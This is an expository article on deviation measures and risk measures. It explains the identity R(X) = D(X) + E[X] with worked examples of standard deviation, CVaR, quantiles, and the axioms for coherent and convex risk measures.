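# Deviation measures and risk measures: how R(X) = D(X) + E[X] links the spread of an uncertain loss to its overall seriousness

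## How bad a loss is and how uncertain it is

A deviation measure assigns an uncertain quantity a number for how far it is from being constant. The best-known example is standard deviation. A risk measure assigns an uncertain loss a single number for how serious it is overall, so that a bank, an insurer or an engineer can compare losses or check a loss against a limit. Examples include the worst possible loss and the average of the worst five per cent of losses. Both kinds of measure belong to probability theory and optimisation, though much of the early work on them came out of finance.

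A short equation connects them. For an uncertain loss X, Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, write

R(X) = D(X) + E[X]

where R is a risk measure, D is a deviation measure and E[X] is the average loss. They describe R(X) as a numerical surrogate for the overall hazard in X, and D(X) as its "nonconstancy". So the badness of a loss equals its uncertainty plus its average size. That looks almost too simple to need a theory. The work lies in finding out which rules may stand in for D and R, and what the choice of one fixes about the other.

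### Random variables and three prospects

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, defined a random variable as "a variable whose value is decided by chance". Here the random variable X is always a loss, so high values are bad and negative values are gains. The unit is usually money, but X can measure anything that someone wants to keep low. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, gives the example of the number of days by which an electrical substation falls short of its intended lifetime. A negative number means that the substation outlasts the target.

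Most of the calculations will use three simple prospects. H is a hazard that causes a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. T is a free lottery ticket that pays 10, which is a loss of −10, with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. S is a sure loss of 6, which still counts as a random variable, with only one possible value.

The expectation, or mean, weights each possible value by its probability and adds up the results:

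E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The mean of H is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. An insurer that covers many independent copies of H will pay out about 1 per policy, so the mean may be nearly all that matters to it. Royset makes the same point about decisions that people repeat many times, and contrasts them with a Mars landing, which isn't repeated often enough for the outcomes to average out.

The essential supremum, sup X, is at the other extreme. It is the smallest number that X exceeds with probability zero. For H it is 10. "Essential" means that outcomes of probability zero are ignored. Probabilities don't otherwise affect it, so sup H would still be 10 if the chance of the loss were one in a billion. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the essential supremum is infinite, which makes it a poor basis for setting a budget.

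### Formulas for spread

Standard deviation starts from the gap between X and its own mean. The recipe is to square the gap, average the squares, and take the square root:

σ(X) = √E[(X − E[X])²]

H has mean 1, so it lies 9 above its mean with chance 0.1 and 1 below it with chance 0.9. The squares are 81 and 1, their average is 8.1 + 0.9 = 9, and the standard deviation is 3. (The average of the squares, before the root, is the variance.)

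Someone who worries only about losses above the average can drop the other half of the calculation. The upper semideviation does this:

σ₊(X) = √E[(max{0, X − E[X]})²]

For H, only the squared deviation of 81 counts, with weight 0.1, so σ₊(H) = √8.1, about 2.85. T has a mean of −1 and a highest value of 0, so it exceeds its mean by only 1, with probability 0.9. This gives σ₊(T) = √0.9, about 0.95.

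The mean absolute deviation, E|X − E[X]|, averages the distances from the mean without squaring them. For H it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. This is well below the standard deviation of 3, because squaring gives extra weight to the rare, large deviation.

### Formulas for the bad tail

Quantiles answer a different sort of question: which level will the loss stay at or below with probability α? In symbols,

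q_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

People in finance call this number value-at-risk. H is at most 0 with probability 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so the 0.8-quantile of H is 0. The 0.95-quantile is 10. Every number from 0 to 10 qualifies as a 0.9-quantile. Royset takes the lowest, while Rockafellar and Uryasev keep the whole interval in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation* (2011).

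A value-at-risk of 0 for a prospect that can cost 10 ought to cause some unease. It would also be 0 if the prospect could cost ten million, since the size of losses beyond the quantile has no effect on the quantile. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, repairs this by adding the average excess, scaled up:

CVaR_α(X) = q_α(X) + E[max{0, X − q_α(X)}] / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8, H has a CVaR of 0 + 1/0.2 = 5. Royset recommends explaining CVaR to practitioners as the average of the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes, and adds that the word "worst" is "sufficiently ambiguous to provide cover for the mathematician". The ambiguity matters for H because the worst fifth of the probability consists of the loss of 10, which has probability 0.1, and another 0.1 taken from the probability of the outcome 0. CVaR weights the two equally, which gives 5. Averaging all outcomes at or above the quantile would instead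 give 1, and averaging only those strictly above it would give 10. The three calculations agree when the outcome at the quantile has zero probability, as with a bell curve.

At level α = 0, CVaR is the mean, and as α rises towards 1 it approaches the essential supremum. The CVaR of H is 1 at level 0, 2 at level 0.5, 5 at level 0.8, and 10 from level 0.9 upwards. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk or superquantile. Royset notes that the original definitions differed slightly and treats the names as synonyms.

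### The same spread, a different loss

| Prospect | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: loss of 10 with chance 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| T: gain of 10 with chance 0.1, otherwise 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| S: sure loss of 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

H and T have the same standard deviation and the same mean absolute deviation (1.8), even though H is something to insure against and T is a free ticket. S has no uncertainty, but it has the highest mean and the highest CVaR of the three. Someone who chose by standard deviation alone would therefore pick S, a certain loss of 6, over the free ticket.

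How uncertain a loss is and how bad it is are therefore separate questions, but the word "risk" has been used for both. Albrecht's *Risk measures*, a review for an actuarial encyclopaedia, distinguishes risk as the size of deviations from a target from risk as the capital or premium that a position requires. Under this distinction, the standard deviation of 3 describes how widely H varies, and the CVaR of 5 could be an amount to hold in reserve against it.

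The table's ranking of S above H depends on the level α. S is a sure loss of 6, while H can be as large as 10. At α = 0.8 the CVaR of H is only 5, but it exceeds 6 once α is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone who looks only at the worst tenth of outcomes will therefore call H the more serious loss. The user chooses α, which is a judgement about how much the tail should count.

Each CVaR already includes the mean, and subtracting it leaves 4 for H, 1 for T and 0 for S. These numbers again look like a measure of spread, since the sure loss gets zero and the others are positive, but now the hazard has a larger spread than the gift. This subtraction is the equation R(X) = D(X) + E[X] rearranged as D(X) = R(X) − E[X].

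The mean and standard deviation together distinguish H from T, but they can't distinguish every pair of decisions whose risks differ. Royset gives two decisions that have the same average loss, −1/3, and the same standard deviation, but whose distributions are mirror images. One can lead to a loss as high as 1, the other to a loss of at most 1/3. Any formula that uses only the mean and standard deviation gives them the same score. CVaR at level 0.8 is 0.404 for the decision with the long bad tail and 0.230 for the other. Value-at-risk at the same level ranks them in the wrong order, with 0.106 for the long-tailed decision and 0.122 for the safer one.

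### From variance to a joint theory

Markowitz's paper is the usual starting point for the use of spread in finance. Markowitz first rejected the rule that an investor should simply maximise expected return, because under that rule a diversified portfolio is never better than every undiversified one. He also denied that diversification could remove all uncertainty, because returns on securities are "too intercorrelated". He proposed a rule with two numbers instead, treating expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. He did not merge the two numbers, so the calculation produces a set of efficient combinations, and the investor picks the one he prefers.

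In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a talk, Heath writes that value-at-risk had become the principal tool for measuring financial risk by the end of the twentieth century, and objects that it can discourage diversification. Royset's survey gives an example in which an investor divides a million dollars between two independent instruments. Each loses 2 dollars per dollar committed with probability 0.1 and gains 1 dollar with probability 0.9. With everything in one instrument, the value-at-risk at level 0.9 is −1 million, which represents a gain. An even split raises it to half a million, even though the chance of losing 2 million falls from 0.1 to 0.01. CVaR at the same level falls from 2 million to 0.65 million.

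Heath co-wrote *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties that a better measure should satisfy and called measures that have them "coherent". The paper also examined existing margin rules and quantile-based methods. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit it with starting the theory of monetary risk measures, which deals with how much capital a position needs.

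Finance had long measured spread and had more recently begun to measure required capital. Three mathematicians, Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, connected the two. The first version of their working paper, *Deviation Measures in Risk Analysis and Optimization* (2003), is dated 22 December 2002. Their companion paper, *Deviation measures in generalized linear regression* (2002), described a one-to-one correspondence between risk measures and a large class of deviation measures as "now known". The journal version of the working paper, *Generalized deviations in risk analysis* (2006), studied deviation measures that include the standard deviation but can treat upward and downward deviations differently. It obtained them by applying risk measures to the difference between a random variable and its expectation. Deviation measures and coherent risk measures correspond one-to-one only if each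 satisfies an extra condition.

### Turning gains into losses

The 2006 paper treats X as a gain, such as the return on a portfolio, so its formula, R(X) = D(X) − E[X], has a minus sign. A higher expected gain lowers the risk.

To convert the 2006 formula from gains to losses, let Y be the gain and X = −Y the loss, so that −E[Y] becomes +E[X]. If we define the deviation and risk of the loss X as the values the original formulas assign to the gain Y, we get R(X) = D(X) + E[X]. Both formulas give H the same risk. As a gain, H is −10 with chance 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its mean is −1, its standard deviation is 3, and the 2006 formula gives 3 − (−1) = 4. As a loss, it has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so its risk is 3 + 1 = 4. From here on, we state results for losses, even if they were first published for gains.

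Converting a gain to a loss changes the sign of the mean. Standard deviation is the same for X and −X, but one-sided measures must switch sides. The lower semideviation of a gain, which measures shortfalls below the mean, becomes the upper semideviation of the loss. For H both are √8.1, and adding the mean gives about 3.85. Changing the sign of the mean but keeping the lower semideviation gives √0.9 + 1, about 1.95, which is wrong because the lower semideviation of a loss measures outcomes that are better than expected.

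## What a deviation measure is

Standard deviation, mean absolute deviation and upper semideviation give three different values for the spread of H. Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin did not choose between such formulas. In 2006 they listed the conditions that a formula must meet to count as a deviation measure. It is a rule D that gives every random variable a value from 0 up to and including infinity, with four axioms:

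- Shift invariance: D(X + c) = D(X) for every constant c.
- Positive homogeneity: D(0) = 0, and D(λX) = λD(X) for every λ > 0.
- Subadditivity: D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y).
- Positivity: D(X) > 0 unless X is constant.

Shift invariance excludes formulas that depend on the level of a loss. The root mean square, √E[X²], equals 6 for the sure loss S, which has no spread. Relative measures, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean, also fail, because adding a fixed fee to the loss changes the ratio.

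Positive homogeneity means that doubling a contract doubles its deviation and that switching from dollars to cents multiplies the deviation by 100, which is not true of variance. Subadditivity means that the deviation of two pooled losses is never more than the sum of their separate deviations, which excludes most formulas built from quantiles. Positivity excludes any rule that ignores some kind of variation. Without it, a rule that gives everything a deviation of zero would count as a deviation measure.

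The list doesn't require D(X) = D(−X), so a deviation measure may treat bad surprises differently from good ones. It also doesn't require D to depend only on the probability distribution of X, a property called law invariance, although all the examples below have it.

### Why only the centred loss matters

Bellini, Fadina and colleagues (2020), in *Parametric measures of variability induced by risk measures*, state the 2006 definition a little differently. They require D(c) = 0 for constants where the list above has shift invariance. The two versions are equivalent. Shift invariance gives D(c) = D(0) = 0 at once, and the other direction takes two lines:

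D(X + c) ≤ D(X) + D(c) = D(X)

D(X) = D((X + c) − c) ≤ D(X + c) + D(−c) = D(X + c)

Both lines use subadditivity and the fact that D is zero for constants; homogeneity isn't needed. Setting c = −E[X] gives D(X) = D(X − E[X]), so the deviation depends only on the centred loss, which is the difference between X and its mean.

On centred variables (those with mean zero), D is nearly a norm, the mathematical generalisation of length. Like a norm, it is zero only for the zero variable, it scales with its argument, and it satisfies the triangle inequality (the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths). The first property holds because D is zero only for constants, and the only constant with mean zero is zero. But a norm must also be finite and give X and −X the same value, and D need not do either. Standard deviation and mean absolute deviation are norms of the centred loss. The root-mean-square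 upper semideviation is not, because it ignores outcomes below the mean and so can differ between X and −X.

*Star-Shaped deviations* (2022) recovers a positively homogeneous D from the set of all variables with D(X) ≤ 1. D(X) is the number by which we must divide X to bring it to the edge of that set, and D is convex exactly when the set is. For a norm, the corresponding set is symmetric about zero, while for an asymmetric deviation measure it extends further in some directions than in the opposite ones.

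### The hazard and the ticket

T has the same distribution as −H, so comparing D(H) with D(T) tests D for symmetry. In the table, inf X is the essential infimum, or best case, and sup X is the essential supremum.

| Deviation measure | How to compute it | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √E[(X − E[X])²] | 3 | 3 |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance from the mean | 1.8 | 1.8 |
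| Mean–median deviation | average distance from the median | 1 | 1 |
| Gini deviation | half the average distance between two independent copies of X | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Upper semideviation, in mean | E[max{0, X − E[X]}] | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Upper semideviation, root mean square | √E[(max{0, X − E[X]})²] | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| Half-range | (sup X − inf X) / 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Upper range | sup X − E[X] | 9 | 1 |
| CVaR deviation at 0.8 | CVaR of X minus E[X] | 4 | 1 |

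Only three of the nine formulas give the hazard and the ticket different values. The symmetric formulas give both the same value, as expected, but so does the upper semideviation in mean, even though it looks one-sided. Deviations from the mean average out to zero, so the upward part always has the same average size as the downward part, and each is half the mean absolute deviation. Ignoring one side makes a difference only when the formula also gives extra weight to large deviations, for instance by squaring them.

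The asymmetry of CVaR deviation depends on the level. At 0.5 it equals the mean–median deviation, so H and T both get 1. Below 0.5 the order can reverse. At level 0.2, for example, H gets 0.25 and T gets 1. CVaR at 0.2 averages the worst 80 per cent of outcomes, so its distance from the mean reflects how good the remaining 20 per cent are. The lottery ticket has an unusually good outcome there and the hazard does not. For bad surprises to count for more than good ones, the level must be above 0.5.

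### Building new deviation measures

If D is a deviation measure, then so is its reflection, the rule that gives X the value D(−X). Reflecting the upper range produces the lower range, E[X] − inf X, which is 1 for H and 9 for T. Averaging a measure with its reflection makes it symmetric:

½[D(X) + D(−X)]

Symmetrising the upper range gives the half-range, which is 5 for both prospects. Symmetrising CVaR deviation at 0.8 gives 2.5 for both. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this second measure the superquantile radius, and it equals ½[CVaR(X) + CVaR(−X)] because the two means cancel. Symmetrising may suit someone who wants to describe a distribution, but it removes the distinction between H and T, which was the main reason for using CVaR here.

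A weighted average of deviation measures is also a deviation measure, and so is their maximum. For example, half the standard deviation plus half the CVaR deviation at 0.8 gives 3.5 for H and 2 for T, while the larger of the two is 4 for H and 3 for T. In both constructions, only one component needs to satisfy positivity, as long as the others satisfy the remaining axioms and are never negative. Combining a rule that misses some kinds of variation with a deviation measure can therefore repair it.

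Bellini and colleagues studied symmetric, law-invariant measures that are additive for losses that rise and fall together, meaning that the measure of the combined loss equals the sum of the separate measures. They proved that, given convexity, positivity and mild technical conditions, every such measure is a mixture of the sums CVaR(X) + CVaR(−X) at different levels. The Gini deviation is one of these mixtures, with weight 1 − α on level α. Standard deviation is not, because it is additive for losses that rise and fall together only if they also move in proportion.

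The minimum of two deviation measures may not be a deviation measure, because it can give a sum of losses more deviation than the losses have separately. Suppose D is the smaller of the upper range and the lower range, so that H and T both get 1. Now let the hazard and the prize occur in different states of the world. The sum of H and T is then 10 with probability 0.1, −10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Its upper and lower ranges are both 10, so D is 10, which is more than 1 + 1. *Star-Shaped deviations* studies measures that arise as minima of convex ones. These minima need not be convex, but they keep a weaker scaling rule, under which doubling a loss at least doubles its deviation.

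### Four doubtful cases

Variance is the most prominent measure of spread that the 2006 axioms exclude. The variance of H is 9, but the variance of 2H is 36, which violates both positive homogeneity (36 is not 2 × 9) and subadditivity (36 exceeds 9 + 9). Adding the mean to the variance also gives a result that depends on the currency unit. In dollars, H has mean 1 and variance 9, so the sum is 10. In cents, the mean is 100 and the variance is 90,000, so the sum is 90,100 cents, or 901 dollars. Rockafellar and Uryasev multiply the variance by a positive coefficient λ. If λ has the unit "per dollar", the two terms can be added consistently, but the user has to convert λ along with the currency.

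The interquartile range, q₀.₇₅(X) − q₀.₂₅(X), has the right units and scales properly. It fails positivity because both quartiles of H are 0, so its value for H is 0. It also fails subadditivity. Three independent copies of H each have an interquartile range of 0, but the chance that all three come out at 0 is 0.9³ = 0.729. This is below 0.75, so the upper quartile of their sum is 10, and the interquartile range of the sum is also 10. Replacing one whole copy with a third of each of the three raises the interquartile range from 0 to 3.33, while the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1.73.

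Bellini and colleagues also show that the interquartile range can fall when a bet is replaced by a more spread-out one with the same mean. They describe this as a lack of consistency with the convex order, under which Y is more spread out than X if E[φ(Y)] is at least E[φ(X)] for every convex function φ. For example, a bet that wins or loses 1 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 1 and an interquartile range of 2. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.1, loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise breaks even has a standard deviation of 4.47 but an interquartile range of 0.

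CVaR minus the mean is a deviation measure, but value-at-risk minus the mean is not, because it can be negative, and a negative amount of uncertainty is hard to interpret. At level 0.8 it equals 0 − 1 = −1 for H and 0 − (−1) = 1 for T. Since a constant gets 0, this rule rates the hazard as less uncertain than a constant and the free ticket as more uncertain than one. CVaR minus the mean is never negative because an average over the worst part of a distribution is never below the average over the whole.

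Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, adds up −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. For H it is about 0.47 bits, and it would be the same if the hazard cost ten million, because the formula uses only the probabilities. Entropy is zero for constants and positive for other discrete variables, so it measures how hard the outcome is to guess. But it is neither homogeneous nor convex. H/2 has the same entropy as H, whereas homogeneity would require half as much. H/2 is also an equal blend of H and the constant 0, so convexity would require its entropy to be at most the average of theirs, about 0.23 bits.

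### Regular and subregular deviations

Variance is too important in statistics to leave out for long. Rockafellar and Uryasev's wider definition, that of a regular measure of deviation, drops homogeneity and replaces subadditivity with convexity:

D((1 − τ)X + τY) ≤ (1 − τ)D(X) + τD(Y) for every τ between 0 and 1

D must still be zero for constants and positive for everything else. It must also be closed, which means that if a sequence of losses converges to X and each has a deviation of at most c, then X does too.

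For a positively homogeneous D, convexity and subadditivity are equivalent. Homogeneity and convexity give D(X + Y) = 2D(½X + ½Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y), and the proof of the converse is just as short. Without homogeneity the two properties can differ; variance, for example, is convex but not subadditive. *A composition between risk and deviation measures* (2015) credits Pflug (2006) with a similar, earlier class called convex deviation measures, defined by non-negativity, shift invariance and convexity.

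The regular definition doesn't include shift invariance, and the earlier two-line proof no longer applies, but shift invariance still follows. For any constant c, the weighted average of X and the constant nc, with weights 1 − 1/n and 1/n, is (1 − 1/n)X + c. By convexity, its deviation is at most (1 − 1/n)D(X), because a constant has zero deviation. As n grows, the average approaches X + c, so closedness gives D(X + c) ≤ D(X). Applying the same argument to X + c with the constant −c gives D(X) ≤ D(X + c), so the two deviations are equal.

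Besides variance, the wider class includes other measures that penalize large exposures heavily. Rockafellar and Uryasev give the example of the log-exponential deviation, log E[exp(X − E[X])]. With natural logarithms, it is 6.70 for H and 0.89 for T. If the hazard's loss is 1 instead of 10, the value drops to 0.059, less than a hundredth of 6.70. A regular deviation can grow faster than the loss but never more slowly, because convexity and D(0) = 0 imply that D(2X) is at least 2D(X). Entropy doesn't grow at all when the loss doubles, so it remains outside the class.

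This definition is still too strict for some machine learning methods. Support vector regression, for example, fits a curve while ignoring all errors smaller than a tolerance ε. Its error measure, the Vapnik error, is E[max{0, |X| − ε}], which can be zero even when X is not. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues therefore introduced subregular measures in *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning* (2025), and kept the definition in their 2026 overview. A subregular deviation is closed, convex, non-negative and zero for constants. It may also be zero for a non-constant X, as long as some multiple λX with λ > 0 has a positive deviation.

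One example of what this permits is the superexpectation deviation in Grechuk and colleagues, which for a positive threshold x is E[max{0, X − E[X] − x}]. They suggest it for studying what drives a portfolio's losses more than, say, 10 billion dollars above the expected loss. With x = 2, the hazard H has a deviation of 0.1 × (9 − 2) = 0.7. The ticket T never exceeds its mean by more than 1, so its deviation is 0. Three times the ticket exceeds its mean by 3 with probability 0.9, so its deviation is 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 0.9. The measure ignores small variation, which the definition allows because any uncertain loss has a positive deviation once it is scaled up far enough.

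The relaxation doesn't help the interquartile range, which is zero for every multiple of H and isn't convex. More generally, it admits no new positively homogeneous measures, because if D(X) is zero, D(λX) is zero for every λ.

### Dispersion without convexity

Statisticians have long used the interquartile range, with good reason. Bickel and Lehmann (1976), in *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models. III. Dispersion*, based their definition of a dispersion measure on an ordering of distributions that are symmetric about a centre. Y is more dispersed than X if, for every distance, Y is at least as likely as X to lie further than that from its centre. A measure of dispersion must preserve this ordering, stay the same when the variable is shifted, and scale with the variable. The definition has no condition on sums, and it allows a variable that isn't constant to have zero dispersion.

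They were concerned with estimation from data, and called the usual estimate of the standard deviation "very unsatisfactory" because it is extremely sensitive to outliers. One remedy is to trim the data, which means discarding the observations furthest from the centre before computing the standard deviation. Suppose 2.5 per cent of the observations come from a normal distribution with six times the standard deviation of the rest. In large samples, the ordinary standard deviation then needs about ten times as many observations as a version with 10 per cent trimmed to reach the same relative precision. With purely normal data, the trimmed version has 0.78 of the ordinary estimate's efficiency.

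But trimming can remove what a risk manager is looking for. The bet that wins 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 with probability 0.1 has a trimmed standard deviation of zero if we discard the most extreme 20 per cent. Zero is a sensible answer if the values of ±10 are recording errors, but not if they are real gains and losses.

More recent definitions of variability can be even broader. Bellini and colleagues require only law invariance, a value of zero for constants, and D(λX) = λᵏD(X) for some fixed power k ≥ 0. The interquartile range meets these conditions with k = 1, variance with k = 2, and the entropy of a discrete variable with k = 0.

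The argument for requiring convexity is that diversification should not be penalised. Föllmer and Weber make this a key requirement for capital rules, and the same reasoning applies to spread. A blend of two positions shouldn't have more measured uncertainty than either position alone. The interquartile range isn't convex, and an investor who minimised it when choosing among the three copies of H would put everything into one copy and regard that as free of uncertainty.

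The argument supports a condition weaker than convexity. It requires a blend to be no more uncertain than the more uncertain of its two ingredients, while convexity requires the blend's uncertainty to be at most the weighted average of theirs. For positively homogeneous measures, the weaker condition implies convexity, because it makes the set of variables with D(X) ≤ 1 convex. Other measures can satisfy the weaker condition without being convex. One example is the square root of the standard deviation, which isn't convex because halving a position reduces it by less than half.

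Convexity applies to a blend that holds a share of each loss. It doesn't rule out an increase in deviation when one of the losses is picked at random. For example, holding half of a sure loss of 0 and half of a sure loss of 6 gives a sure loss of 3, which has a standard deviation of 0. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two to face gives a standard deviation of 3.

Some losses become more uncertain when we diversify. If X has a Lévy distribution, its tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, and the average of two independent copies of X has the same distribution as 2X. A law-invariant deviation measure satisfying the 2006 axioms would need 2D(X) ≤ D(X). Since D(X) is positive for any non-constant X, it would have to be infinite. The interquartile range stays finite and doubles, so it is more informative here. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid such cases by considering only losses with finite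 E[X²].

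## What a risk measure is

A deviation measure can't tell anyone whether a loss fits a budget, because it ignores the level of the loss. The sure loss S has a deviation of zero and still costs 6. Rockafellar and Uryasev start their account of risk measures from the budget. An uncertain loss X may be below a limit C in some outcomes and above it in others, so "X is at most C" is neither true nor false. They give meaning to a looser claim, that X is "more or less" at most C, by putting a single number in place of X:

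X is acceptably below C if R(X) ≤ C

Each choice of R gives the condition R(X) ≤ C a different meaning. If R is the mean, X is at most C on average. If R is the 0.95-quantile, X is at most C with probability at least 0.95, and if R is the worst case, X never exceeds C. If R is the mean plus two standard deviations, the average loss is below C by a safety margin of at least two standard deviations. For example, suppose the hazard H is a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, and the limit is 5. H meets the limit when R is the mean (1), the 0.8-quantile (0) or CVaR at level 0.8 (exactly 5). It exceeds the limit when R is the mean plus two standard deviations (7) or the worst case (10).

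S fails all of these tests because each one gives a constant C its own value, R(C) = C. Royset makes this the only condition in the definition of a risk measure. It excludes two common tools. The probability of exceeding a limit, which engineers use to judge reliability, can only be 0 or 1 for a constant. Expected disutility, the average of a penalty on the loss, usually violates the condition too. For example, Royset's penalty max{0, X}/(1 − α) turns the sure loss of 6 into 30 at α = 0.8.

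The same number also ranks losses, with the lower value preferred. In another of Royset's examples, a firm chooses between two costs. One is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1, and the other anywhere from −8 to 2. The second has the lower mean (−3 against −0.25), but the first has the lower CVaR at 0.8 (0.75 against 1).

### The axioms

R(C) = C leaves room for some very strange rules, so most authors ask for more. They choose from five properties:

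- Cash additivity: R(X + c) = R(X) + c for every constant c.
- Monotonicity: R(X) ≤ R(Y) if X ≤ Y in every outcome.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: R(λX) = λR(X) for every λ > 0.
- Aversity: R(X) > E[X] unless X is constant.

Cash additivity means that adding a fee of 3 to H raises its risk by exactly 3. Rockafellar and Uryasev don't assume it, because it follows from R(C) = C if R is convex and closed. The proof is the earlier one for the shift invariance of regular deviations, except that the constant adds c to the bound instead of zero.

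Because of this property, no rule can be both a risk measure and a deviation measure. Adding a constant to a loss raises a risk measure by that constant but leaves a deviation measure unchanged. A rule F that did both would need F(0) = F(0 + 1) = F(0) + 1, which no finite number satisfies. A rule can also be neither. For example, the standard deviation plus half the mean rises by 0.5 when we add a sure loss of 1.

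Monotonicity compares losses outcome by outcome, not just by their distributions. Combined with cash additivity, it gives R(X) ≤ sup X, so the required reserve never exceeds the worst possible loss. Together the two properties also limit the effect of valuation errors. If two estimates X and Y of the same loss never differ by more than 1, then X ≤ Y + 1 and Y ≤ X + 1, so R(X) and R(Y) differ by at most 1.

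With a subadditive risk measure, a head office can limit total risk by limiting the risk of each part. If two trading desks each keep their risk below 50, their combined risk is at most 100, however the two losses interact. Quantiles aren't subadditive. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. The 0.95-quantile of each loan is 0, because the chance of no loss is 0.96. The chance of no loss on either is only 0.96² = 0.9216, so the 0.95-quantile of the pair is 100. A bank could hold the loans in two subsidiaries and report a value-at-risk of 0 for each. CVaR at the same level is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, well under the sum of 160. Föllmer and Weber give a general recipe for failures of subadditivity, using two events that are each too unlikely to affect the quantile but together are likely enough to change it.

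The usual argument for positive homogeneity is that a change of currency shouldn't alter the risk. But the property also covers changes in the size of the position, where it is more contentious.

A risk measure R is averse if it is always higher for an uncertain loss X than for a certain loss equal to its average, E[X]. Since R gives the constant E[X] its own value, this means that R(X) > E[X] whenever X is uncertain. In their 2006 paper, Rockafellar and colleagues call this property strict expectation boundedness.

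### Acceptance sets and required capital

Föllmer and Weber approach R from the side of a supervisor, who first decides which positions are acceptable. The set of these positions is the acceptance set. If the owner of a loss X sets aside an amount m, the remaining loss is X − m, and the risk is the least amount that will do:

R(X) = the smallest m for which X − m is acceptable

We can also start from R and call a loss acceptable when R(X) ≤ 0. The two descriptions agree because cash additivity gives R(X − m) = R(X) − m, which is at most zero exactly when m is at least R(X). For example, with CVaR at 0.8, the owner of H must set aside 5. This leaves a loss of 5 with probability 0.1 and a gain of 5 otherwise, which has a CVaR of 0. When R(X) is negative, the owner may take out −R(X).

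Without cash additivity, R(X) may not work as an amount of capital. For example, the root mean square of H is √10, or about 3.16. Setting aside 3.16 in capital increases the root mean square of the position to about 3.70.

A supervisor could, for example, accept X whenever E[exp(X)] ≤ 1, a test that penalises large losses very heavily. Setting aside m divides the expectation by exp(m), so the smallest sufficient amount is

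R(X) = log E[exp(X)]

This is the log-exponential risk measure, which is convex but not positively homogeneous. Consider a bet that loses its stake with probability 0.1 and wins the same amount with probability 0.9. Under this measure, the bet is acceptable up to a stake of log 9, about 2.2. Under a positively homogeneous measure such as CVaR, it is acceptable either at every stake or at none. CVaR at level 0.75 is −0.2 times the stake, so a 10 per cent chance of losing a million is acceptable, and would remain so even if the owner took out 200,000. CVaR at level 0.9 equals the full stake, so the bet is unacceptable at every size.

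Föllmer and Weber find this questionable "from a financial point of view" and prefer measures that are convex but may lack homogeneity. The currency argument doesn't rule such measures out, because we can write the log-exponential measure as s log E[exp(X/s)] and convert s with the currency, like the coefficient on the variance. Another reason they give is that the owner may be allowed to put the supporting capital into other assets instead of cash. This option can only lower the requirement or leave it unchanged, but if there are limits on how much of those assets the owner may trade, a positively homogeneous measure can lose its homogeneity while remaining convex.

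The previous section found that a ban on penalising diversification doesn't force a deviation measure to be convex. It does force a cash-additive risk measure with finite values to be convex. Let R satisfy only the weaker condition, that a blend is never riskier than the riskier of its two ingredients. Set aside R(X) against X and R(Y) against Y, so that both positions have risk 0. A blend of the two, with weights λ and 1 − λ, then has risk at most 0. But that blend is λX + (1 − λ)Y minus the sum λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y), and cash additivity lets us move the sum to the other side:

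R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y)

### Where the examples fall

Every rule in the table is cash additive. The positively homogeneous ones are convex exactly when they are subadditive. The multiplier λ is positive.

| Rule | Monotone | Convex | Positively homogeneous | Averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean under other probabilities | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Quantile (value-at-risk) | yes | no | yes | no |
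| Mean plus λ standard deviations | not in general | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus λ times the variance | not in general | yes | no | yes |
| Log-exponential | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CVaR, at levels between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Han, Wang and Wu (2025) set out the standard finance terms in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*. A risk measure is monetary if it is monotone and cash additive. A convex risk measure is a monetary one that is also convex. The mean plus standard deviation is a convex function, but it isn't a "convex risk measure" because it isn't monotone. A coherent risk measure is a convex risk measure that is also positively homogeneous. Rockafellar and Uryasev call a risk measure regular if it is closed, convex and averse and satisfies R(C) = C.

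A risk measure can be coherent, averse, both or neither. CVaR and the worst case are coherent and averse. The mean is coherent but not averse, the mean plus standard deviation is averse but not coherent, and the quantile is neither.

For the second row, suppose that H is flood damage and a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 0.05 instead of the true 0.1. The mean under the forecaster's probabilities is 0.5, below the true mean of 1, so the rule isn't averse, even though it passes every test for coherence. A pessimistic forecaster wouldn't make it averse, because a forecast that puts the mean of X too high puts the mean of −X too low. The rule also isn't law invariant, because a fire that costs 10 with the same true probability of 0.1 gets a different value from the flood if the forecaster thinks the fire is more likely.

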